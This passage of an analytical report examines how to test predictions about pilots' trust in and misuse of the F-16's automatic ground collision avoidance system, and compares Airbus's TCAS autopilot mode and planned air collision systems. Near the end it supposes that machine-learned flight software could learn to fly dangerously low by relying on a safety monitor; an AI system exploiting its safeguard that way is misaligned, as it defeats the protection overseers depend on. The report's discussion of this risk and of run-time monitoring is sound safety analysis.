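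| 3. Pilots accept a system that acts without asking | Overrides of well-timed recoveries | The same pilots' first months with the system | After a year, pilots still override more than a quarter of them |
| 4. Some pilots fly lower or more aggressively | Minimum height and recovery timing on similar flights | The same pilots before fielding, and squadrons still waiting for the system | The share of pilots who lose half a second of margin is less than 5 percentage points higher than in the waiting squadrons |
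| 5. Some pilots think only others need it, and may switch it off | Share of flights with the system off, by reason, and pilots' estimates of their own risk | Pilots in the same unit who think they do need it | Pilots who think they don't need it switch it off no more often |
| 6. The chevrons change how pilots fly | When pilots pull out of low attacks | The same pilots with the chevrons shown and hidden | Timing differs by less than a tenth of a second |
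| 7. Younger pilots accept it more readily | Trust scores and use of the switch | Pilots of different ages with similar flying hours | Older pilots trust and use it at least as much |
| 8. Rumour damages trust | Trust before and after a false story spreads | Squadrons that have not heard the story | Trust falls no further where pilots heard it |

A result that is not statistically significant would not refute any of these predictions. To refute the prediction about lower flying, the whole 95% confidence interval would have to lie below the threshold of 5 percentage points. A small study that finds "no significant change" would usually have an interval that extends well above that threshold.

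### Recording how pilots flew before they had the system

To test for misuse, researchers would compare each pilot's minimum heights and recovery timing before and after the system is fielded. The flights have to be similar, because a pilot who moves from air defence to ground attack will fly lower whatever equipment is on board. Researchers could compare attacks of the same type on the same range, and analyse day and night flights separately.

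Recovery timing is the number of seconds a pilot has left, when starting to pull up, before Auto-GCAS would act. For an aircraft without the system, engineers can calculate this afterwards by running the software on recordings of its flights.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, ran a similar analysis of a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. They used the positions that aircraft had broadcast to reconstruct the paths of more than 8,000 flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, and checked whether the system would have intervened. It would have intervened needlessly on more than 30% of flights, especially around airports. Some of these activations would have interrupted pilots who were practising emergency landings or touch-and-go landings, where the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again.

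Hook and colleagues wanted to find nuisance activations before any pilot experienced them. The same calculation would give F-16 researchers a baseline. If the software would have activated on one flight in 500 before it was fielded, and activates on one in 250 afterwards, pilots are getting into danger twice as often.

Activations are common enough to make the study practical. The field study's figures imply that about 13% of pilots who have never had an activation experience one each year. Among 500 such pilots, about 65 would have one in a year. With data from one year before fielding and one year after, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 60% in that number.

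Counting activations alone would miss pilots who use the chevrons to pull up just before the system acts, so researchers should also count the times the margin dropped below one second.

The Air Force already collects recordings for a similar purpose. The Air Force Safety Center's *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* describes how analysts use data from routine flights to establish how crews normally fly, then look for drift from that baseline. The analysts have looked at groups of crews from the outset, according to *So, What Can I Do With MFOQA Analysis?* (*The Mobility Forum* magazine, 2022), which presents the method as a way to show how a whole community performs a given task.

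Group averages are a poor way to look for misuse by a minority. If 5 pilots in 100 gave up a full second of margin and the other 95 flew as before, the average would fall by only a twentieth of a second, which nobody would notice. Researchers need to see how much each pilot changed, but they don't need the pilots' names.

Another way to get a baseline would be to install Auto-GCAS and let it run its calculations for a few months without intervening. This would give cleaner data, but it would be very hard to defend if a pilot flew into the ground while the software was on board but not allowed to act. Recordings from before installation avoid that problem.

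### Squadrons that wait as a control group

A pilot's margin may shrink for reasons unrelated to Auto-GCAS, such as new tactics or another year of experience. Technicians cannot modify every aircraft at once, so squadrons that get the system later can serve as controls for those that get it first.

The usual method of analysis is called difference-in-differences. Researchers calculate the change in the squadron that received the system, then subtract the change over the same period in a squadron that did not. In this invented example, the figures are the average margin on low attacks, in seconds:

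| Squadron | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received Auto-GCAS | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Still waiting | 4.1 | 3.8 | −0.3 |

The estimated effect of Auto-GCAS is −0.6 − (−0.3), or −0.3 seconds. Using only the equipped squadron's change would have doubled the estimate. Comparing the two squadrons only at the end would have given −0.4 seconds, because the equipped squadron already flew with slightly less margin at the start.

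The method assumes that, without Auto-GCAS, both squadrons would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can prove this, but monthly figures from the year before fielding would show whether the two had been changing by similar amounts. The assumption would fail if one squadron went to war during the study. It would also be doubtful if commanders gave the system first to the squadrons they worried about most, so it is best to set the order by lot.

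Installing the system in the waiting squadron repeats the test. If margins shrink in each squadron soon after its own installation date, a change in tactics across the Air Force is no longer a good explanation. But the first squadrons to get the system make poor controls for later ones. If their pilots are still gradually flying lower, subtracting that drift would make the system's effect on the later squadrons look too small. At least a few squadrons should therefore wait until the end.

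Two squadrons would not be enough, because one new commander could produce the whole difference. Six squadrons can be divided into three early and three late in only 20 ways, so even if Auto-GCAS had no effect, the three early squadrons would show the three largest drops in margin one time in 20. With eight squadrons, four early and four late, there are 70 ways, and the equivalent result would occur by chance one time in 70.

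Suppose four squadrons of 20 aircraft wait a year for the system and each aircraft flies 200 hours. At the old rate of 0.7 ground collisions per 100,000 hours, they would have about a one in nine chance of losing an aircraft that the system might have saved. It would be wrong to delay installation for the sake of the research, but drawing lots to decide the order would be acceptable because the same number of squadrons would wait anyway.

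### Measuring the same pilots more than once

The field study's published summaries do not separate returning pilots from newcomers. A code number for each pilot would fix this.

Following the same pilots would also require far fewer of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation, a study that compares two separate groups needs about 128 pilots in total. A study that measures the same pilots before and after needs about 21, if their two scores have a correlation of 0.7. That correlation is a guess, but the heights a pilot flies on the same range should be fairly consistent.

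Koltai and colleagues wanted a field study to establish which causes of pilots' scepticism matter most, and at what stage. This requires several measurements during the first year, when opinions are changing, and fewer after that. The researchers should also follow pilots who transfer out, at least with a final questionnaire.

Pilots who learn to fly the F-16 with Auto-GCAS already on board have no earlier F-16 flights without it for comparison, so they belong in a separate group. They may be the more worrying group, because experienced pilots who fly lower because of the system are departing from a habit that new pilots may never have formed.

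### Why pilots switch the system off

A researcher who counts the flights with Auto-GCAS off but doesn't record the reasons would learn little about disuse. Suppose a squadron flies 1,000 flights, and the system is off for at least part of 120 of them. The reason is close formation on 80 of those flights, a unit rule on 20 and a technical fault on ten. On another seven, the pilot forgot to turn the system back on. Only three flights had it off because the pilot didn't want it.

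Only 0.3% of flights fit the prediction about confident pilots who think they do not need the system, although the headline figure of 12% could be read as a sign that pilots were rejecting it. The seven cases in which pilots forgot the switch may matter more for safety, because those pilots believed they were protected.

The aircraft's recorder can show when the system was off, and pilots can tick a box after landing to give the reason. The recorder can also be used to check the pilots' answers. If a pilot ticks "close formation" but the system stayed off during a low attack half an hour later, either the pilot forgot to turn it back on or the stated reason was not the real one. Recording the minutes spent near the ground with the system off is therefore better than counting flights.

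To test the prediction properly, researchers would also have to ask pilots how likely they think they are to fly into the ground, and how likely the average pilot in their squadron is. Nearly all of them may rate themselves as safer than average, but the prediction is that the pilots with the biggest gap between the two answers will be the ones who turn the system off.

### Observing squadrons and asking about activations

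The British military already sends specialists to find out how a unit works before anything goes wrong there. *A Trend Analysis of Human Factors Issues in UK Military Aviation*, by Weedon, Cutler and Revell, describes this programme, called Operational Events Analysis. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other, spends five to ten days with a unit, interviewing a cross-section of its people and watching them plan flights, hold debriefings and team meetings, and carry out engineering work.

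Between March 2013 and May 2015, the Royal Air Force's aviation psychologists wrote 13 reports on such visits and seven on accidents and incidents. They used one framework for all 20 to sort problems by type and by when they take effect, and to trace how each could contribute to an accident. Weedon and colleagues then identified 31 themes across the reports and judged eight of them critical. A second specialist checked the themes, and a similar check would have strengthened the coding of the test pilots' interviews.

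One finding suggests that a visitor can learn things a questionnaire might miss. Very few people reported overt pressure, but they were highly motivated, short of colleagues and had too much to do, and together these created a sense of pressure that nobody had imposed. If Auto-GCAS leads fighter pilots to fly lower, it could well happen in the same way, without any instructor telling them to.

A visitor to an F-16 squadron could hear how instructors teach students to use the chevrons in strafing runs and learn who decided that the system should be off in formation. Most F-16s have only one seat, so the visitor couldn't watch from the cockpit, but could sit in on debriefings where pilots replay their display recordings. People may behave better when a visitor is present. A stay of one or two weeks gives them some time to get used to the visitor, but probably not enough if the squadron has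 something to hide.

These visits are a good way to discover practices, but thirteen visits cannot establish how common a practice is across an air force. Weedon and colleagues' trends are patterns in reports rather than rates per flight.

Activations are too rare for a visiting researcher to observe many, so each one should trigger an interview with the pilot. The interview should take place before the squadron watches the recording together, because afterward it is hard to separate the pilot's memory from the squadron's verdict. The essential questions are whether the pilot had noticed the danger, had already decided to pull up, and thought the recovery came too early. When an activation may have prevented a crash, the pilot's answers are the only evidence of what the pilot was going to do.

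If an interviewer can't get there in time, the pilot could record an account alone. In *Exploring Facilitated Debriefing Techniques Using a Diary Study*, Pruchnicki and Rao gave flight simulator instructors recording pens so that they could describe their observations aloud right after a debriefing. They chose speech because writing is laborious, and asked for the recording immediately so that the instructors would forget less.

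Researchers should hold the same interview after some randomly chosen low flights without an activation. They could then check whether pilots think the same way on those flights as they do before an activation.

### How much data the study would need

Zero events is a common result in safety research, and easy to over-read. If each flight carries the same small chance p of an event, the chance of N flights without one is (1 − p)^N. The upper 95% limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

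(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After the 1,670 faultless recoveries in flight tests, the true failure rate of Auto-GCAS could still be as high as 3/1,670, or about one in 560. That rate is reassuring for a manoeuvre most pilots will experience once or twice. By the same rule, the fleet would have to fly about 4.3 million hours without a ground collision to show that such crashes had fallen by at least 90% from 0.7 per 100,000 hours, which would take 36 years at 120,000 hours a year.

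A more modest claim needs less time. Suppose an air force used to lose one aircraft a year to ground collisions and then has a run of years without a loss. A sceptic says that the system has only halved the rate, to one every two years. If so, the chance of t years without a loss is:

e^(−0.5t)

This falls to 5% when t is about six. After six clean years, the sceptic's explanation is no longer a good one, and it is fair to say "at least halved".

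Even a system that had cut losses by 90%, to one every ten years, would have only about a 55% chance of going six years without one. If a single aircraft were lost, it would take about nine and a half years in total to rule out the possibility that the system had only halved losses. The system exists to prevent crashes, but researchers who want an answer about pilots' behaviour within the length of a normal career should measure margins and switches.

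Surveys raise a different problem, because pilots on the same base share commanders, briefings and gossip. Two pilots from one base provide less information than two from different bases. For a survey of n pilots, with m from each base and a correlation of ρ between the answers of pilots on the same base, the effective sample is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the first survey's 142 pilots had come evenly from ten bases, an average of 14.2 from each, with a within-base correlation of 0.05. The divisor would be 1.66, so the 142 pilots would provide about as much information as 86 independent ones. The confidence interval for the correlation between trust and aggressive flying would widen from [−0.03, 0.30] to roughly [−0.07, 0.34].

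Each additional pilot recruited from the same ten bases would add less to the effective sample size, which could never exceed 10/0.05, or 200. Spreading the same 142 pilots over 20 bases would give an effective sample size of about 109, so visiting another base is usually better than pursuing the last few replies at the current one.

The correlation would be far higher for switching the system off, since whole units do so together. At a within-base correlation of 0.5, the 142 pilots would provide about as much information as 19 independent pilots. A study of disuse therefore depends more on the number of units than the number of pilots, and needs as many units as possible.

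### Getting access to the data

Some of the most useful evidence is in files that researchers cannot publish. Kirtland Air Force Base says that "privileged safety information" covers investigators' deliberations and anything people tell them under a promise of confidentiality. The safety community may use this information only to prevent mishaps and may not release it to the public. An Air Force spokesperson quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* said that confidentiality lets people give a full account of a mishap without risking disciplinary action.

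Researchers could sign non-disclosure agreements, as aircrew commonly do, but they would then know things they couldn't report. They would do better to avoid the privileged files and collect their own data: margins and switch positions from routine flights, and interviews that pilots agree to for research. When an activation leads to a safety investigation, the research interviews should stay separate from the investigation's interviews, so that nobody has to decide later which one a pilot's remark came from.

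Recordings of combat missions and tactics may well be classified, but a study of misuse doesn't require the aircraft's location or target. An analyst with clearance could do the calculation at the base and release only the type of flight, the margin in seconds, the software version and a code for the pilot. Restricting the study to training flights would remove most of the remaining secrecy problem, but it would reveal nothing about combat, where the temptation to fly lower may be greatest.

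Fear of discipline is harder to address, because the formal protection is weakest for deliberate rule-breaking, which this study would most need pilots to reveal. The rules quoted in The Mobility Forum forbid commanders to use such data to downgrade a crew's qualifications or to monitor how individuals perform. But the Air Force Safety Center's *Control before performance in Air Combat Command safety* describes a 2005 Pentagon memo that makes an exception for "suspected willful disregard of regulations and procedures". A pilot who deliberately flies below the permitted height, relying on Auto-GCAS, might fall within that exception and would have good reason not to volunteer for the study.

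The simplest way to protect pilots is to keep them anonymous. An organisation outside the Air Force could issue the code numbers, keep the list that links them to names, and destroy it when the study ends. The Air Force would first have to agree in writing not to ask for the list. Researchers could also protect pilots by studying margins instead of rule-breaking, since a pilot can give up a second of margin without going below any legal limit. Because the study has to follow individuals to detect change, lawyers would need to confirm that the ban on monitoring individuals permits following a code number for research.

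The people who want to know whether the system works are often those who built or bought it. Lachance lists the Air Force Flight Test Center and the F-35's collision avoidance programme among the organisations for which the laboratory ran its field study. Developers should still take part, because they understand the recordings best. They could explain the data and check the software, while an independent team recruited the pilots, ran the analysis and had the right to publish whatever it found. That team should publish its thresholds and method in advance. It would also benefit from including a researcher who expects to find misuse and will look in places that an enthusiast might not.

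Finally, Auto-GCAS would change during the study. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the squadron that tested the system before fielding went on testing fixes for problems that pilots found in service. Researchers can record the software version for every flight and use the updates to test pilots' responses. If half the squadrons get a fix for nuisance activations first, the other half can serve as a control group, and researchers can see whether pilots override the system less often when it interrupts them less. An urgent safety fix should go to every squadron at once, even though this would spoil the comparison.

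### Which predictions can still be tested on the F-16

A fleet receives a new system only once, so some of these opportunities are gone. US squadrons have flown with Auto-GCAS for over a decade, and pilots' trust was already very high by the third year of the field study. Researchers can no longer watch their trust grow from a low starting point, or learn how quickly they got used to a system that acts without their approval. Student pilots still arrive every year with no experience of it, but they have heard about the saves, and probably watched the video, before their first flight.

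Four of the predictions could still be tested well on the F-16. Researchers could use staggered software fixes to test whether acceptance depends on late activation. Switch records could show whether pilots who think they don't need the system turn it off. Since the chevrons can evidently be turned on or off, a squadron could fly some practice attacks with them and some without. A survey that included older officers could settle the question of age fairly cheaply.

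Researchers can test the effect of rumour only partly by experiment. It would be unethical to spread a false story, so they have to wait for one to arise and already be measuring trust when it does. But they could give some squadrons a briefing that corrects common mistakes before others receive it. If rumour and confusion are still lowering trust, it should rise first in the squadrons briefed early. Trust is already near the top of the scale, though, so it may have little room to rise.

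The prediction about lower flying is the hardest to test in the US F-16 fleet because it requires recordings from before 2014, which may exist. The Air Force Safety Center says its flight data programme is 20 years old, so it would have started several years before Auto-GCAS entered service. If the archive includes F-16 flights from that time and has enough detail to reconstruct their paths, engineers could calculate margins for pilots who had never flown with the system. Some of those pilots would still have been flying F-16s after it was introduced.

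A cleaner study is possible in Israel, which has only now contracted to fit Auto-GCAS to its F-16s. Its air force could record a full baseline, randomize the order of installation and follow the same pilots throughout. Israeli pilots differ from American ones in training and in how often they fly in combat, and their air force may be unwilling to publish anything. But the system and the type of aircraft would be the same. Each squadron's baseline would have to be recorded before its aircraft are fitted.

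Otherwise the test will have to wait for the next system. The most likely candidate, which Defence Blog calls the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, combines Auto-GCAS with software that prevents collisions between aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* described it as near transition to service when Auto-GCAS had ten saves. For this system, the equivalent of flying lower would be flying closer to an opponent in a practice fight, which researchers could measure as the seconds left before the software would separate the two aircraft.

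Pilots would already have trusted Auto-GCAS for years before using the combined system. That makes the combined system a poor test of how trust begins but a demanding test for misuse, because pilots who already believe the software will keep them from hitting the ground have good reason to expect it to protect them in a dogfight too.

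## How field findings change systems that take control

In August 2016, two years after fielding began, the squadron at Edwards that had flight-tested Auto-GCAS was testing fixes for problems that had come up in service, according to Thuloweit. The Air Force does not seem to have published a list of those problems, but the field study gives some idea of them. Pilots reported early faults that they attributed to hardware, and in the second year they became concerned about a new kind of nuisance. They were still waiting for a fix for the nuisance in the third year, so the wait probably lasted a year or more.

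The development tests were unlikely to reveal a problem like that. Airman Magazine's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on only 103 test flights, or about 16 per flight, which is nothing like ordinary flying. If a needless activation happened on one ordinary flight in 500, the chance of seeing at least one in 103 ordinary flights would be about 19% (1 − 0.998¹⁰³). At that rate, a fleet that makes 80,000 flights a year would have about 160 needless activations a year.

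Squadron pilots also got the chevrons, which some test pilots had wanted off by default. The Air Force does not appear to have explained how it chose this setting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an audible warning sounds with the chevrons before the system takes over. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the chevrons as an aid in strafing runs, and there is no public sign that anyone changed the display in response.

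The display would be hard to improve. Engineers could make the chevrons meet half a second before the recovery begins, which would give some margin to pilots who time their pull-out by them. But pilots would soon learn the offset, and the chevrons would lose the feature pilots liked, which was showing exactly when the recovery was coming. Hiding the chevrons during gun attacks would remove a warning from a dangerous manoeuvre. Without recordings of when pilots pull out, nobody can tell whether either change would make strafing safer, so leaving the display alone was probably reasonable.

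One early result supports the designers' decision to let a conscious pilot add to the automatic recovery. The first pilot saved by the system pulled 7 g instead of the automatic 5 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft recovered 1,680 feet above the ground. The automatic recovery alone would still have cleared the ground, but by only about 400 feet.

### The F-35 and the older F-16s

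The F-35 received Auto-GCAS about seven years earlier than planned. AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* credits the test community at Edwards with pressing for this. The testers drew on their experience with the F-16 and the F-22's ground collision system. Casem (2019), in *F-35 AGCAS recommended for fielding*, adds that Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the F-35 tests, briefed two members of Congress in November 2017. Those members and two colleagues then wrote to the Secretary of Defense asking for the system as quickly as possible. Hamilton could not say how much difference this made.

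Their case was that the system saves lives, which the F-16 had already shown. Neither account mentions whether F-16 pilots had started to fly lower. This is understandable, since a few rescues are much easier to explain to a politician than a change in recovery margins. But the field evidence that sped up the F-35 version would have looked better if pilots had misused the system, because flying lower would have led to more rescues.

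Hamilton worried about misuse and told F-35 pilots not to treat the system as a "crutch". They should fly as if it were not there and regard any rescue as a bonus. In the same article, however, the test pilot Raven LeClair calls it a stepping stone to a combat autopilot that could manoeuvre to defeat incoming threats. Koltai and colleagues had feared that promoting a safety system as a combat improvement would encourage pilots to use it as one. A commander's warning is easy to give and may well help, but it does not change the system's design.

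For the older F-16s, the obstacle was hardware. Thuloweit describes the Edwards squadron testing the hybrid flight control computer in 2016, and Taiwan is still waiting for it ten years later. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), reports that the defence ministry approved adding Auto-GCAS to an upgrade of the country's F-16s in 2019. Because the aircraft have analogue computers, the work had to follow the American schedule for the hybrid computer, and completion slipped from 2026 to 2028.

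In January 2026 one of Taiwan's upgraded F-16s crashed into the sea. Taiwan's air force wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work, and in July the Americans released new flight control software for both sides to test and began shipping the modification kits. 自由時報 does not report whether Auto-GCAS would have prevented the crash or whether the letter sped anything up. The crash made the delay more embarrassing, but the design was not in dispute, and Taiwan had already wanted the system for years.

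Other fleets are adopting the system. NEWSru.co.il reports that Israel's contract is worth tens of millions of dollars. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic attack aircraft. Everstine's *U.S. Air Force Adding Auto GCAS To T-7As* reports that the US Air Force will also add it to the T-7A trainer.

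The trainer is the most interesting of these for the predictions about trust because its students may never fly a fast jet without the protection, and novices showed more potential for complacency in the first F-16 survey. An instructor could turn the system off for some lessons so that students learn to judge for themselves when they are too close to the ground, but the least skilled pilots would then face the greatest risk.

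### Airbus lets the autopilot obey TCAS

Airlines had a clearer problem with TCAS commands. In HindSight (2008), Eurocontrol's safety magazine, the Airbus engineer Paule Botargues reported that some pilots in service had done the opposite of the command, and many had responded late or too strongly. The consequences included injuries in the cabin and aircraft straying from the altitudes that controllers had assigned.

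Botargues blamed surprise and stress, which the procedure made worse. To follow a command, the pilot had to switch off the autopilot and the flight director (the display bars that show how to steer), then adjust the aircraft's pitch by hand until its vertical speed moved out of a red zone and into a green one. Pilots seldom fly this way, and they had to start just as they heard that another aircraft might hit them.

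Airbus's answer was to connect TCAS to the autopilot. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* explains the sequence:

1. When TCAS first alerts the crew to nearby traffic, the new mode arms itself and the display shows that it is ready.
2. If TCAS issues a command, the mode engages. With the autopilot on, the aircraft flies the manoeuvre. With it off, the flight director's bars show the pilot what to do, and they reappear if the pilot had turned them off.
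3. The aircraft aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green zone.
4. Once the danger has passed, the aircraft heads back towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

The pilot can return to the old procedure at any point. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, a reference page on aviation safety, the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, with an acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g. The designers of TCAS had assumed that pilots would respond in close to this way, but radar shows that many do not.

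Airbus demonstrated the mode to seven airlines, and Botargues reports that all of them thought it was a fundamental improvement. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, certified it for the A380 in August 2009, according to Airbus' *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009).

Evidence on results is still limited after so many years. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of the cases in which TCAS issued a command. Airbus takes this as confirmation that crews have confidence in the mode. The finding is good evidence of reliance, because it comes from recordings of crews who could have taken over, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the mode or left it on because their airline told them to.

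Airbus does not say how many commands there were. If these long-haul flights averaged eight hours and had one command per 7,000 hours, as in Eurocontrol's radar data, there would have been about 150 commands. The 95% confidence interval around 91% would then run from roughly 85%, which is still high, to 95%.

An autopilot can also stay on without flying the command correctly, although this should be rare. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership that develops air traffic systems, modelled how automatic responses affect safety. In the model, they brought significant benefits if they began within four seconds, whatever share of aircraft had the equipment and however well other pilots complied. A response at the slow end of the three-to-five-second range would not meet that condition. The model also can't be used to find faults that would appear only in service.

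Researchers could test the mode well in the field, because the same types of aircraft fly with and without it. In September 2021, 31% of A320-family aircraft and 33% of A330s had it enabled. They could compare radar recordings of the two groups, allowing for differences between airlines. If the mode works as intended, weak and late responses should be rare among the aircraft that have it.

The fix also spread slowly. Twelve years after the first certification, about two-thirds of Airbus's most common airliners still flew without it. Airbus points out that many of them already had the necessary equipment and only needed the function activated. So when Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often fly TCAS commands incorrectly, some of the aircraft already had the equipment to fix the problem. More data on pilots would not have helped much, because airlines still had to decide that activating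 the function was worth the trouble.

### Removing the alarm instead of the pilot

Recordings also showed that many TCAS commands were unnecessary, which called for a different fix. According to Nelson's 2013 Airbus slides, *AP/FD TCAS and TCAP*, more than half of all commands occur when one aircraft is climbing or descending towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The first aircraft is about to level off, but TCAS projects its current path onward and predicts a collision.

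Regulators first responded by asking pilots to slow their climb or descent as they approached the assigned altitude. Airbus considers this effective but not always the best option, because pilots have to remember to do it. Airbus added a function that reduces the vertical speed automatically, but only when TCAS has already detected traffic. In most such cases, TCAS then issues no command.

The second function is arguably the better of the two changes because it removes pointless commands, which give crews a reason to doubt later ones. The automatic TCAS mode only gets the aircraft to respond properly to a command that may be pointless. Auto-GCAS's designers similarly put avoiding interference above avoiding collisions.

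FlightGlobal reports that ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS, estimates statistically where the other aircraft is likely to be and uses this to filter out many commands when the risk is low. Installation will not be compulsory, so the system may spread as unevenly as the automatic mode did.

### Two fighters on a collision course

The US Air Force wanted similar protection for fighters. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, the second largest category after ground collisions. Its Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and manoeuvres at the last instant to avoid a collision. On its own, the system doesn't account for the ground, so avoiding another aircraft could lead to a crash into terrain. The laboratory therefore combined it with Auto-GCAS in the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System.

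Another fighter is much harder to avoid than a mountain, which is on the map and doesn't move. An aircraft that begins a 5 g turn is about 80 feet off its previous path after one second and 320 feet off after two (half the acceleration times the square of the time), so a prediction based on old information could steer one aircraft into the other. For full protection, the aircraft have to keep sending each other their position, speed and altitude.

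This requirement delayed fielding. The laboratory showed in flight tests in 2017 that the combined system worked, but with a data link suitable only for tests. Squadrons needed an encrypted link with high data rates, and none was available. The laboratory was also developing an F-35 version with the United Kingdom, with flight tests planned for the summer of 2022, and Kevin Price expected the same problem with that aircraft.

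The Pentagon projected that the combined system would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 across the F-16 and F-35 fleets. Price said that the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to midair collisions, though none since 2016, and that another loss would not be surprising. Price's caution looks sensible because one collision can destroy two aircraft. If there was one such collision every two years, four years without a loss would happen about 14% of the time. If aircraft were instead lost one at a time, at a steady rate of one a year, that would happen only about 2% of the time, and four clear years might suggest that the danger had already fallen.

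*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an Air Force notice from September 2024, still describes the combined system as the first of its kind and mentions no plan to field it. No announcement that it had entered service appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The researchers had asked pilots whether they would trust the system long before the Air Force had a radio link it could run on.

### What 166 fighter pilots expected

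The pilots' answers are still useful because the system may yet be introduced. In the second year of the Auto-GCAS field study, the researchers gave the 131 F-16 pilots they interviewed, and 35 F-22 pilots, short written descriptions of two future systems, the air collision system and an autonomous wingman (a robotic aircraft that would fly itself and carry out general instructions from the lead pilot). They asked the pilots what would be the biggest barrier to trusting each system.

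Pilots worried most that the air collision system would interfere with their flying or be unreliable. They did not want it to stop them from getting close to another aircraft in a practice dogfight or a battle damage check. Some feared that in close formation it would steer them away from one aircraft and into another. F-16 pilots doubted the connection between aircraft, a concern that turned out to be well founded, and F-22 pilots thought the system might put them at a disadvantage in combat. Pilots could see its value as a last resort if it almost never interfered.

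These worries are more serious for the air collision system than for Auto-GCAS. In the first year of the field study, pilots turned Auto-GCAS off for formation flying and battle damage checks. They lost little protection as long as they remembered to turn it back on, because the ground was not usually the main danger during those tasks. If they turned the air collision system off for the same tasks, they would lose its protection just when another aircraft was a few feet away. Counting only the minutes with the system off would therefore badly underestimate the lost protection.

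Pilots had broader objections to the wingman. They expected leading it to add to their already heavy workload. They doubted that it could adapt to something new, disliked that no human would be making decisions, and asked who would be accountable for what it did. Some mentioned the risk that it could be hacked or fly into them. Pilots also saw clear benefits, such as sending it against the most dangerous targets or having it carry extra weapons.

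The interviewers asked for a barrier, so pilots were bound to name some, and they were judging the system from a description. Like the test pilots' forecasts about Auto-GCAS, their answers are predictions that can be checked only once the system is in service. After the interviews, an expert on the air collision system showed some pilots a video of a successful test in which two aircraft passed close together at high speed. The researchers saw the pilots' trust rise almost at once, though nobody measured the change properly. They recommended showing pilots videos of failures as well, since a film of one success could make a newcomer trust the system too much. That is good advice for Auto-GCAS too, because its most famous video also shows a success.

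### When learned software flies the aircraft

Software trained by machine learning can now fly a fighter for much longer than Auto-GCAS does. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the first flight of an F-16 that the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, modified for this purpose. The pilot can pass control to the software and take it back with a switch. An earlier DARPA programme used the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, to show that such software could fly a dogfight. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software.

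A switch protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices a problem in time to use it, and Auto-GCAS exists because pilots often notice too late. An alternative is run-time assurance, in which a second, simpler system monitors the learned one and takes over when the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers can't check every response of a large neural network, but they can check a rule for when to roll upright and pull up. Auto-GCAS already does this job for human pilots, and in principle it could do the same when a learned system is flying.

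The predicted misuse of safety systems by pilots could also occur in software that flies the aircraft. If engineers train the software in a simulator where the safety system always prevents a crash, there are no crashes to penalise, and the software may learn to fly very close to the ground and rely on the safety system. The result would be the same as when a pilot flies lower because of Auto-GCAS, but it wouldn't require overconfidence or competition. Engineers can discourage this by penalising every activation of the safety system during training. They can also measure it much more easily than in pilots, by running the same software without the safety system.

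People still have to supervise the software, and their reactions are less well understood. The University of Iowa's experiment and the earlier one on trust during a dogfight both used people who knew they were in an experiment. Neither result shows how closely a squadron pilot would watch the software after many uneventful flights.

### What the rules require after deployment

Developers will get that answer only if someone collects the data, and the rules require only some of it. The US Air Force requires F-16 units to report Auto-GCAS activations but not flights with the system off. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for further testing when a system changes after its operational tests, but it applies to weapons, and a change in how pilots behave would not count as a change to the system.

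In Europe, airlines must monitor flight data from their large aircraft, so they could routinely check how pilots respond to TCAS. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning is closer to what a study of pilots' trust would need. EASA asks developers to decide in advance which data to record in service, then use the data to check that the design's assumptions still hold. If a design assumes that the crew will notice a mistake within a few seconds, the developer should have to find out whether crews do. But the guidance isn't binding, and EASA wrote it mainly for software that assists or works alongside a person.

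### Which features of Auto-GCAS would suit other systems

Fighter pilots accept Auto-GCAS partly because it acts late and pulls hard. The automatic TCAS mode starts gently and well before the aircraft would meet, and crews leave it on nine times out of ten. A better general principle is that the system should do what a competent operator would do, at about the time that operator would do it, since late, hard action doesn't fit both cases. In a fighter this means a 5 g pull in the last second and a half, while in an airliner with passengers standing in the aisle it means an earlier maneuver of a quarter of a g.

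The requirement not to interfere with the task transfers more directly, but it gets harder to meet the closer the task brings the pilot to the danger. A fighter pilot can usually attack a target without nearly hitting the ground, but a dogfight requires flying close to another aircraft.

The Airbus display also suggests an answer to the trouble with the chevrons. In Botargues's description, the autopilot aimed for a vertical speed 100 feet per minute inside the green zone. The version in service aims for 200, which makes it easier for the crew to see that the aircraft has responded. The display shows whether the automation is doing its job, which gives crews no reason to take more risk. Chevrons show how much room is left, which is useful, but crews can exploit that information by taking more risk. A display of the first kind is therefore safer when the designer has a choice.

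Recording the system's state is important for every system and takes little effort. Airbus could report the 91% only because its aircraft record whether the autopilot is on. The equivalent for Auto-GCAS would be the share of low flying done with the system switched on, which the Air Force could calculate but does not seem to have published.

### Ambiguous danger and longer control

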